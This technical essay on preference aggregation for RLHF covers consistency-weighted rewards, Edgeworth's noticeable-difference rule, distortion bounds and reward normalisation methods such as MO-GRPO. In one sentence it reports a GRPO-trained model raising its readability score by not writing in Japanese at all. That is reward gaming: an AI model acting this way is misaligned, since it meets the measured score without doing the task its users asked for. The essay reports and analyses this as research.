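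An example from Shirali and colleagues uses the same numbers. Three equally common types of user compare summaries of different lengths. The first type values a long summary three points above a medium one, and the other two types each prefer the medium summary by one point. The pooled share for the long summary is again 49.7%, so the medium one narrowly wins. They regard this as a fault of pooling, because they take the three-point gap to be a strong preference. If the first type were instead three times as consistent and cared no more than the others, the users would make the same choices, but the medium summary would have the higher total utility and pooling would have picked the right answer.

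Another of their examples has two types of user and three answers. Type A's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and type B's are 3, 9 and 4. The totals are 9, 10 and 8, so the second answer has the highest average reward. If both types become twice as noisy, the pooled ranking of the first two answers reverses, but the ranking by average reward stays the same. This holds because the noise changes equally for both types. If only type B becomes twice as noisy, a developer who fits separate rewards for each type will find 1.5, 4.5 and 2 for B. The totals become 7.5, 5.5 and 6, and the second answer drops from first place to last.

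Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. For example, a pooled share of 49.7% for X could come from the three people above, whose summed rewards favour X, or from three people who each pick X 49.7% of the time, whose summed rewards favour Y.

A developer who can ask every type about every pair can recover the sum by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. In the three-person example, everyone picks X with probability 0.953 × 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.069, and everyone picks Y with probability 0.047 × 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.025. The odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of X, as a summed gap of one point implies. Most unanimous labels favour X because the first person picks Y much less often than each of the other two picks X. In a test with simulated users who preferred different lengths, a reward model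 trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of cases, compared with 89.6% for one trained on ordinary pooled labels.

Real reward models can also miss disagreement that the labels do record. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), two datasets in which several people judged each pair. The reward gap should be small when people are evenly split between two answers. But a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated 1-to-5 ratings gave contested pairs an average gap of 1.22 points, compared with 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed. The average gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

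Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for Bradley–Terry models, even those trained on every individual label. Developers often make matters worse by replacing the labels for each pair with the majority's choice, which makes a 3–2 split look the same as a 5–0 one. In theory, a divided minority narrows the gap when labels are pooled, but in these models it often does so only slightly.

### People who never waver

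Without a penalty on large rewards, the fitted reward gap between X and Y is infinite for someone who always picks X. In a sum across people, that person would overrule everyone whose gap is finite, so the penalty determines how much that person's preference counts.

Suppose each of three people compares X and Y ten times. The first picks X every time, and the other two each pick Y eight times. For each person, the developer fits a gap between the rewards for X and Y, with a penalty of k/2 times the gap squared.

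| Penalty k | First person's gap for X | Combined gap of the others for Y | Winner by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.79 | Y |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 2.61 | X |
| 0 | Infinite | 2.77 | X |

The developer can change the winner by changing k, even if nobody's choices change. A pooled model would not have this problem here, because only 14 of the 30 labels favour X, so Y wins at any positive k and also with no penalty.

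Developers usually choose such penalties for numerical reasons. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) keep all scores finite by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. They note that if the unpenalised problem has a solution, a light enough penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. This holds for a single shared ranking, but when each person has a separate reward function, a lighter penalty can leave every person's ranking unchanged and still reverse the ranking by summed reward, as in the table.

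*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes each annotator by a list of weights on shared reward components and uses a squared penalty to keep the weights finite. Freedman observes that the overall size of these weights plays the role of β. In the proposed system, the annotators' reward models vote by rank, so this size does not affect the result.

Annotators rarely see the same pair twice, so in practice a model estimates a person's consistency from how well their choices fit a pattern it can represent. Always picking the shorter answer fits such a pattern perfectly. But a simple model may underestimate the consistency of someone who balances length against tone and accuracy, even if that person would repeat every choice exactly.

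### Gaining weight by exaggerating

An annotator who knows how the developer will use the labels can gain influence by answering more consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for pooled training. In their model, an annotator multiplies their true preferences by a number ν and chooses answers with the probabilities that the exaggerated preferences imply. The annotator's utility from the trained model rises with ν, so more exaggeration is always better for them. For example, a person who would naturally pick Y 73% of the time gains by picking it 95% of the time.

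In a pool of annotators, the gain from exaggerating levels off as a person approaches one full vote. Once all annotators always pick the answer they prefer, they can't exaggerate any further, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can then gain by misreporting. They also describe voting rules that prevent exaggeration by counting only which side each person takes on each question.

When rewards are summed, a person can gain influence without limit by answering more consistently. In the original example, the two people who favour Y could each start picking it 90% of the time. Their fitted gaps would rise to 2.2 each, enough to outweigh the first person's 3. The first person could respond by picking X 99% of the time, which gives a gap of 4.6. If this continues, each person ends up always picking the answer they prefer, and the penalty and the number of labels then determine the weights.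 A check for false preferences would not detect this, because nobody has to lie about which answer they prefer.

Some proposals explicitly give more weight to consistent annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score, which combines how stable their answers are over time, under different framings and in different orders. One version treats a low score on any of these measures as disqualifying. Weighting by reliability gives people unequal votes even in a pooled model.

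### When annotators are judging the same fact

Weighting people by consistency is good statistics if they are all estimating one true quality. Suppose three people check which of two translations is more accurate. The first is right 95.3% of the time and says X. The other two are each right 73.1% of the time and say Y. If X and Y were equally likely to be better beforehand and the checkers make independent errors, the odds in favour of X are

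(0.953/0.047) × (0.269/0.731)² = e^(3 − 1 − 1) ≈ 2.7.

X therefore has a 73% probability of being the better translation, although the majority chose Y. The exponent is the same sum that made X win at the start, and here the weights of 3, 1 and 1 are exactly right.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove a related result for a model in which all annotators share the same scores but differ in consistency. With enough data, estimating each person's consistency gives strictly more precise scores than treating everyone alike. In one of their examples, couriers judge the difficulty of delivery routes. Each route has a real workload to estimate, and the couriers disagree because some know more than others. Xie and colleagues limit their method to judgments of this kind, which they distinguish from satisfying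 individual preferences.

The CrowdBT model that Chen and colleagues introduced also assumes a single true ranking. It gives annotator k a quality η_k, the probability that the annotator agrees with the true preference between two items. If the items have scores s_i and s_j, the probability that the annotator picks item i is

η_k · σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) · σ(s_j − s_i).

At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5 the annotator is equally likely to pick either item whatever the scores, so their labels have no effect on the ranking. At η = 0 the annotator tends to pick the worse item, so each of their answers counts as a vote for the other item. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the scores with the annotator qualities fixed and estimating the qualities with the scores fixed.

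Chen and colleagues tested CrowdBT on 491 documents with known reading levels, using 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which text was harder. With the same penalty, CrowdBT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the plain Bradley–Terry model and 68.6% for a model that gives each annotator a separate noise level. The improvement is small, perhaps because most annotators did the task well. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) adds that CrowdBT cannot detect workers whose answers are biased, or extract any information from those answers.

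Chen and colleagues recommend starting the fitting procedure with the assumption that every annotator is reliable. In one simulation, where annotators were right only a third of the time on average, the model fitted from this starting point put just 10.9% of pairs in the right order, almost reversing the ranking. When the researchers first checked each annotator on five pairs with known answers, the figure rose to 89.7%. Without such a check, the procedure estimates an annotator's quality only from agreement with the other annotators.

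### When annotators hold different values

That measure of quality causes problems when people want different things. Suppose 70 annotators always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. If CrowdBT initially treats everyone as reliable, it will learn that short answers are better. It will then give the 30 a quality near zero and reverse their labels, so all 100 people count as supporters of short answers. A pooled Bradley–Terry model would record 70% support for short answers. Separate reward functions would preserve the minority's preference and weight it by the minority's own consistency.

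Reliability can therefore mean agreeing with oneself or agreeing with others. The two tend to go together when there is one right answer, because careful judges converge on it. A person with firm but unusual values is reliable only in the first sense. They gain influence when a developer sums separate rewards, and lose it when a developer scores annotators against a consensus.

Two groups of researchers have interpreted the disagreements in the same datasets in opposite ways. The first, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary that need not be the one correct answer. They estimate how often each annotator matches it, drop the pairs that come out as ties, and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.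 On MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. When they used the method to train two language models, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for Llama-3-8B but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of their other comparisons showed gains.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Different preferences for answer length contributed to 38% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Overall, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguity and different values, and that the method of aggregation determines which interpretations a model can still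 learn from.

The benchmark gains fit either reading. Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, and Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided. A higher win rate could come from removing mistakes or from removing minority tastes that differ from the judge's preferences. A reliability weight helps find the better answer when annotators disagree because some of them missed a factual error, but when they disagree about length, using the weight is a political choice about whose taste the model will follow.

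## The view that choice noise supplies a common unit

Summing rewards gives extra weight to people who choose more consistently. A developer can treat this as a fault to correct or argue that these people should have the extra weight. An old argument in economics supports the second position. On this argument, the smallest improvement a person can notice is the unit of that person's welfare, and each unit counts equally no matter who receives it.

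### The smallest noticeable improvement

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) derives Edgeworth's rule from a condition on choices.

They start from a fact about perception that textbook economics leaves out. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1, yet most people care whether their coffee is sweet. In a model that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1956, person i therefore prefers x to y only if

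u_i(x) − u_i(y) > δ_i,

where δ_i is the person's just noticeable difference. The threshold gives utility a natural measuring rod. If x is more than four noticeable steps above y, and y is less than two steps above z, every utility function that describes these choices with the same δ_i must show the same step counts.

In the theorem, each person receives a bundle of goods and cares only about that bundle. Society also has preferences over complete allocations, with a threshold δ_0 of its own. Utilities are continuous, and from any bundle a person could become noticeably better or worse off. The main axiom is Consistency: if two allocations differ only in one person's bundle, society prefers the first if and only if that person does. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, across allocations that lie whole noticeable steps apart for everyone, social utility must then be

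u_0 = c + Σ (δ_0/δ_i) · u_i.

Each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. If Ana's utility rises by exactly δ_Ana, her just noticeable difference, and no one else's changes, she does not notice, so society must be indifferent. She notices any larger rise, so society must prefer it. Social utility must therefore rise by exactly δ_0, society's own just noticeable difference, whatever utility the others have. The same holds for Ben, so k steps for Ana and m steps for Ben add (k + m)·δ_0.

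The "only if" half of the axiom introduces the comparison between people, because it forbids society to be more sensitive than the person affected. With the "if" half alone, society could multiply Ana's term by any number above 1, or use a rule that is not a sum. A planner who wants to respond to improvements too small for Ana to notice would reject the "only if" half, and would then have to assume outright that one person's step counts as much as another's.

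The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same rule in 1975 from a different axiom, under which x is socially better than y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. In a later comparison of the two theorems, Ng points out that Consistency fits only private goods and self-centred preferences. A language model that gives everyone the same answers is more like a public good, because changing it affects all its users at once. Ng fixes this by holding other people's utility levels constant instead of their bundles, and the proof still works. However, choices alone are then not enough to apply the axiom, because they cannot show that everyone else's utility stayed exactly the same.

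### From thresholds to Bradley–Terry rewards

Psychologists usually set the threshold at the difference that a person detects 75% of the time. An annotator with consistency β_i picks the better answer 75% of the time when the utilities differ by ln 3/β_i, or about 1.1/β_i. Taking this as δ_i gives

Σ u_i/δ_i ≈ (1/1.1) · Σ β_i·u_i.

The right-hand side is the sum of the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards, apart from the factor 1/1.1 and the personal shifts, neither of which affects the ranking of answers. A developer who adds those rewards without adjusting them is therefore following Edgeworth's rule, with each noticeable step equal to 1.1 points of reward.

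If everyone's noise is logistic, the choice of 75% doesn't affect the relative weights. A threshold of 90%, for example, would double every δ_i. But the threshold does affect the relative weights if the shape of the noise differs between people. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same utilities and the same β, but Ben reports the opposite of his judgment one time in five. His weight is 58% of Ana's at a threshold of 60%, and 46% at a threshold of 75%. Above 80%, he has no noticeable differences and drops out of the sum.

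Logistic choice also avoids a problem with thresholds, which give no weight to losses too small to notice. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom would let society take a cent from one person, who does not notice, to give another a noticeable gain. Summed rewards do count such losses. A person choosing between two answers 0.01 points apart picks the better one only 50.25% of the time, but if 1,000 people each lose 0.01 points, the total falls by 10 points.

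### Strength of preference in anonymous choices

With enough comparisons from each person and the same β for everyone, summing their rewards identifies the answer with the highest total utility. Most datasets have only a few labels per annotator, but noise still helps, because people with little at stake choose less consistently and their votes partly cancel out. Suppose 60 people would each gain 0.1 from answer y, and 40 would each gain 0.8 from answer x. Without noise, y wins 60 to 40, as it would if the 60 cared deeply and the 40 hardly at all. If everyone has β = 5, the 60 pick y 62% of the time and the 40 pick x 98% of the time. Answer x, which has the higher total utility, then gets 62% of the labels.

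How much average utility can a method still lose with such data? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy).

A distortion of 1 is perfect. The analysis assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. At β = 5, a person choosing between an answer they value at 1 and one they value at 0 picks the worse one 0.7% of the time.

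Halpern and colleagues note that pooled labels can be used to recover the average utility gap exactly only if choice probability rises linearly with the gap. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so ten people with a gap of 0.1 each shift the pooled share of choices more than one person with a gap of 1.

Gölz and colleagues turn this flattening into a lower bound. At β = 5, imagine that 2.5% of users get utility 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. The other 97.5% get 0.01 from every answer except a. These proportions make every comparison an even split, so the labels give no clue which answer is a. Yet a's average utility is 0.025, while each of the others averages 0.010. With many possible answers, a method can hardly ever guess right. In general, if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

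D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The bound is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10. It grows because the choices of very consistent people, like ordinary votes, show almost nothing beyond the order of their preferences. With two or more comparisons per user, the bound still holds for every method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Other methods can do better by using information about which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preference types in the population.

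### Guarantees for particular training methods

Nash learning, which trains a policy on win rates instead of rewards, reaches this bound exactly. The proof uses one inequality. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·u − (σ(β) − ½)·v.

Let u be a user's utility from the Nash policy's answer and v their utility from the best permitted policy's answer. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted rival, so the left side averages at least zero. The average of u is therefore at least (σ(β) − ½)/(β/4) = 1/D(β) times the average of v. This holds for any reference policy and any limit on how far the trained policy may move from it.

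Standard preference training does worse. Without a limit on how far it can move from the reference policy, it always gives the answer with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then more than D(β) and at most D(β)², which is about 6.4 at β = 5.

When the trained policy must stay close to the reference policy, the loss can grow exponentially in β. In one example, almost every comparison involves an answer c that the reference policy almost never produces. Most users like c best and get a little utility from a, while a tiny minority likes only b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the minority reliably picks it. The reward model therefore ranks b above a. Since the trained policy cannot move to c, it settles on b, even though most users prefer a to b.

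Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), trace this failure to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and those that the reference policy produces. They study standard training with clipping, which caps the fitted rewards. If the compared answers come from the reference policy itself, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. In a representative case with a mismatch, it grows roughly as β·B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between any answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference policy. The exponential result is therefore a reason for caution about reusing comparison data from a different model, but a weak argument against standard training itself.

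A policy with high average utility across all users can still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy whose answers can depend on which groups a user belongs to. Groups can overlap, and each user supplies one comparison. With enough data, every group's average utility is at least 1/D(β) of what the best single policy for that group would achieve. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

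| Method | Conditions | Distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per user, many answers | At least D(β) | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning | Any reference policy and limit | D(β) | 2.5 |
| Standard training | No limit on departures | More than D(β), at most D(β)² | 2.5 to 6.4 |
| Standard training | Limit, badly mismatched comparisons | Can grow exponentially in β | No fixed figure |
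| Standard training with clipping | Comparisons drawn from the reference policy | Proportional to β | Constant not stated |
| Group-conditioned policy | Every listed group, judged against its own best policy | At most D(β) | 2.5 |

### What the guarantees cover when consistency varies

Neither Nash learning nor the group-conditioned method takes β as an input. The common β enters only when someone reads the result as a statement about welfare, and Brodkey and colleagues list it as a formal assumption. Suppose it is false. Let β_max be the highest consistency in the population, and define

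v_i = β_i·u_i/β_max.

These new utilities also lie between 0 and 1, and they satisfy

β_max·[v_i(x) − v_i(y)] = β_i·[u_i(x) − u_i(y)].

A population with utilities u_i and mixed consistencies therefore makes the same choices as one with utilities v_i in which everyone has consistency β_max. All the theorems apply to the second population, so they guarantee a share of the best achievable average of v_i. The average of v_i is a consistency-weighted average of u_i.

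The best answer measured by v_i can be much worse than the alternative measured by u_i. In one example, half the users have β = 5 and get a utility of 0.3 from answer x and 0 from y. The other half have β = 1 and get 0 from x and 1 from y. The first half pick x 82% of the time and the second half 27%, so x wins with 54% of the labels, and both Nash learning and unrestricted standard training always give x. Measured by v_i, x is better, with an average of 0.15 against 0.10 for y. Measured by u_i, x averages only 0.15 against 0.50 for y. This is a loss by a factor of 3.3, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 2.5 for the case where everyone has β = 5.

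Equal-weight welfare keeps a weaker guarantee if β has a known range. Applying the inequality for Nash learning to each person with their own β_i, and taking the least favourable values, gives a distortion of at most

β_max / (4·[σ(β_min) − ½]).

For consistencies between 1 and 5, the bound is 5.4. No method can guarantee a smaller value from one anonymous comparison per user, because the population with the hidden answer a can be rebuilt with β = 1 for the minority and β = 5 for everyone else. The bound grows without limit as β_min approaches zero, since random answers reveal nothing about what people want.

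For a follower of Edgeworth, each person's choice noise defines the unit of welfare, so the consistency-weighted average is the quantity worth maximising, and the theorems cover it. For anyone who thinks welfare has a size independent of choice noise, the common β is a factual assumption about annotators, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that assumption is.

### The zero point in a ratio of welfares

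Even if everyone truly has the same β, utility levels still can't be compared between people. Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it depends on where each person's zero is set. In the last example, adding 0.7 to both utilities of each person in the first half gives them 1 from x and 0.7 from y. All utilities are still between 0 and 1, and everyone makes the same choices as before. But the averages become 0.50 for x and 0.85 for y, and the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

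The range from 0 to 1 supplies the missing zero by treating utility 0 as the same floor for everyone. The theorems' bounds then hold even for the worst placement of people's utilities above that floor. Gölz and colleagues point out that this assumes less than the usual conditions in voting research, such as requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1. No finite bound would hold without an upper limit, because stretching the range has the same effect as raising β. The floor at zero is also needed because the trained policy's average utility could otherwise be zero or negative, which would make the ratio meaningless.

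Brodkey and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference in welfare, which needs no zero. Let R be the average utility that a group's members would get if each received their own favourite answer, minus the average they get from the best single policy for the group. With unlimited data, their policy falls short of that best single policy by at most

(D(β) − 1)·R.

The shortfall suits comparison data better than the ratio does because it depends on differences in utility, not levels. Adding a constant to one person's utilities cancels out of both sides of the bound. The bound requires that no person's best and worst answers differ by more than 1 in utility. At β = 5, the shortfall is at most about 1.5·R, and it is zero if the members share a favourite answer that the limit on departures permits.

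### Noticing more and gaining more

Argenziano and Gilboa raise a case that is uncomfortable for their own rule. A connoisseur and another person are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many noticeable steps between the bottles and the other person hardly any, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. That seems unfair, particularly if the connoisseur acquired the taste by being rich enough to drink good wine.

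They reply that the example leaves out time. If drinking good wine refines a person's taste, giving some to the novice now creates more noticeable steps later, so a rule that adds up steps over a lifetime will favor doing so. This answers the complaint about unequal opportunity, but the rule still gives the ordinary bottle to a person who will never acquire the taste.

The steps may also not be equal in size. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* asks on what grounds even the person feeling the weights could judge the step from weightlessness to a barely noticeable weight equal to the next step up. Argenziano and Gilboa can answer that they never claimed the steps feel equal. They present "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference) as a moral principle, and rely on psychology only to count the steps.

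That answer makes the principle depend on its moral appeal, which comes largely from their examples. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, and a poor person is more sensitive than a rich person to what $100 buys. Both notice more because more is at stake for them. An annotator may notice more for that reason, or because they know the subject or read both answers to the end. The principle gives the same extra weight in every case. Ng finds the sum of noticeable steps compelling but holds that where people's preferences and their happiness diverge, happiness should ultimately count, and a unit taken from the noise in their choices cannot show where the two diverge.

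## The view that everyone's rewards should be normalised

Edgeworth's rule takes each person's unit of welfare from the noise in their choices. A developer who thinks that noise has no moral significance can instead choose the unit on grounds of fairness, by rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range or the same variance before adding them.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) lists several beliefs that could lead someone to normalise everyone's rewards. They might think that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and everyone's worst outcomes are equally bad. They might think that some people have more at stake than others, but that nobody's unusually strong preferences should dominate a joint decision. Or they might think that there is no fact about how one person's utility compares with another's, and want a common scale only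 to reach a fair agreement. Evidence that people differ in how much they care would count against the first belief, but not against normalising to give people equal influence.

### Equal ranges

Range normalisation converts each of a person's utilities to

(u_i(y) − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i),

so that everyone's least preferred option gets 0 and everyone's favourite gets 1. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up the results. If a developer applies the formula to fitted rewards for one prompt, r_i = β_i·u_i + b_i(x), the shift b_i(x) cancels in the subtractions and β_i cancels in the division. The rule therefore works under cardinal non-comparability, where an ordinary sum does not. In the earlier example of three people with β = 3, 1 and 1, everyone's gap becomes 1, and Y wins by two to one.

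The scores of options between the two ends still depend on the assumed shape of the noise. If Ana picks X over Y 73% of the time and X over Z 95% of the time, Y scores 0.66 on her scale under the logistic curve and 0.49 under the linear one.

The rule avoids the impossibility theorems by giving up independence, since its ranking of two options depends on everyone's best and worst options. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) accept this deliberately in *Relative Utilitarianism*, and open with a quotation arguing that choices can show who prefers x to y more strongly only through comparisons with other options, so any measure of preference strength based on choices must violate independence. They then weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting social preferences respond to strength of preference, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

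Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof of a closely related theorem. Everyone, including a social planner, has preferences over lotteries that follow expected utility theory. If Ana is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of her favourite option and a 40% chance of her least favourite, her normalised utility for Y is 0.6. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a planner who respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the weights can be any positive numbers. Börgers and Choo fix them with three axioms about the rate at which the planner trades one person's chance of getting their favourite option, as opposed to their least favourite, against another person's chance:

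- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when one person revalues a redundant option, which is an option that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- Anonymity: the planner treats people symmetrically.

Separability means a person's weight can depend only on that person's own preferences. Under invariance, those preferences can change one option at a time without changing the weight, so the weight cannot depend on them at all. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The theorem needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people.

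As a moral defence of range normalisation, the theorem is only as strong as its axioms. Börgers and Choo offer these axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and do not defend them on moral grounds. Invariance is the most questionable axiom, because it means that how a person values the options between their best and worst has no effect on that person's weight.

### Equal variances

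Suppose Ana values five of ten answers at 1 and the other five at 0, while Ben values one at 100, one at 0, four at 48 and four at 52. Range normalisation shrinks Ben's gap between a 48 and a 52 to 0.04, but leaves Ana's gap between an answer she likes and one she doesn't at 1. In a choice among Ben's eight middling answers, Ana can therefore count 25 times as much as Ben, because he loves one other answer and hates another.

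Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which lowers the ratio to about 11. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it mainly for moral theories, which pose the same formal problem as people. Someone might be 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% confident that lying is always wrong. Under range normalisation, this person should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their family.

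One argument for normalising variance is geometric. If we write a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space, the points with all coordinates equal form a line that represents indifference. A person on that line has no influence on how a sum ranks the options, so distance from the line is a natural measure of influence. Euclidean distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities. But if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to range normalisation, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

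Another argument is based on how much a person gains, by their own rewards, when the group's choice gives them slightly more weight. If we know nothing about what the others want, the chance that the extra weight switches the choice from y′ to y is proportional to the gap between the person's rewards for the two options. The benefit of the switch is also proportional to that gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. For two randomly drawn options, the average squared gap is twice the variance of the person's rewards. People with equal variances therefore gain equally from a little extra weight.

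The same calculation shows when an annotator does best by reporting truthfully. An annotator who is one of many and knows nothing about the others does best by maximising the covariance between their reported and true utilities. If the variance of the report is fixed, the truthful report achieves this. If the range is fixed, the best report gives 1 to every option above the annotator's own average and 0 to every option below it, which turns the sum into approval voting.

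People again have an incentive to lie when they know the others' preferences. Suppose Ana's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0.8 and 0, and she knows that Z has no chance of winning. By pretending to dislike Y as much as Z, she raises her gap between X and Y from 0.2 to 1 under range normalisation, and from 0.46 to 2.12 under variance normalisation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying, unless one person dictates the result. Both methods do stop people from gaining influence by the simpler tactic of answering every question more consistently, because β cancels.

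### Win probabilities as rewards

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a practical problem caused by the missing unit. Their method uses a few of a user's choices to infer a short list of numbers, z, and feeds z to the reward model along with the answer, so that one network can represent a different reward function for each kind of user. In a test with a small language model and simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled model. But the size of the rewards varied greatly with z, which made it harder to train a single policy that adapts to every user.

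Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability of beating other options:

r̃(y,z) = average over y′ of σ(r(y,z) − r(y′,z)).

In a maze task with simulated users, policies trained on these win probabilities succeeded more often than policies trained on unscaled rewards or on rewards divided by the largest reward. Dividing each user's rewards by their average failed badly, probably because the zero point is arbitrary. The average can therefore be close to zero, which inflates the rewards, or negative, which reverses their order.

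They call the probabilities "appropriately scaled" across users. The new rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but they need not fill that range. The next table compares two people, one with β = 4 and the other with β = 1, who choose between two options. The spread is the difference between the options' win probabilities.

| Utility gap | Spread at β = 4 | Spread at β = 1 | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
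| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

With a gap of 1, the win probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02 for the first person and 0.73 and 0.27 for the second, so the more consistent person still has about twice the spread. With a small gap, nearly all of the fourfold difference in consistency remains. Range normalisation would make the ratio of the spreads exactly 1 in every row.

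Adding win probabilities across people gives the same Borda ranking as an ideal pooled reward model, because an answer's total is proportional to its average win rate in the whole population. This does not count against Poddar and colleagues' method, which trains a policy to follow each user's own rewards without adding them across users.

### Normalising during training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a language model by having it write several answers to each prompt and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. When there are several reward functions, GRPO normally adds the rewards, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to get the training signal. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the largest spread then dominates this signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of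 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding:

A(y) = Σ_i [R_i(y) − mean(R_i)] / sd(R_i),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the answers in the group. Replacing R_i with a·R_i + b, for any positive a, leaves its term unchanged. The shift b cancels in the numerator, and a appears in both numerator and denominator. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that K uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal, or 0.71 when there are two.

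They tested the method on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability score of a Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese at all. A language model judge preferred the GRPO version to the original model 36% of the time, and preferred the MO-GRPO version to the original 69% of the time.

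If each reward belongs to a person, MO-GRPO amounts to variance normalisation over the answers that the model has just written. As the model changes, so do those answers and everyone's weights. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that if the developer intends weights w_i, separate normalisation in effect uses weights proportional to

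w_i / s_i(π),

where s_i(π) is the spread of reward i under the current policy π. The intended weights survive only if all the rewards in use have the same spread, or if just one reward has any weight.

Suppose a developer wants Ana and Ben to count equally. Early in training, their rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 4, so normalising gives them effective weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Later the model learns to avoid the answers that Ben strongly dislikes, and his standard deviation falls to 0.25. The weights are now 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben, although the remaining differences between answers are trivial to him.

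Rownak and colleagues studied a hybrid vehicle powertrain with six costs, including fuel use and emissions. When they normalised each cost separately, changing the requested weights had little effect on the resulting policies. The costs already had a common scale, so the intended weights had a definite meaning that normalisation could distort. Different people's raw rewards have no common scale, which weakens the objection that normalisation distorts the weights. The drift in the trade-off during training is still a problem, because the developer chose neither the initial trade-off nor the final one.

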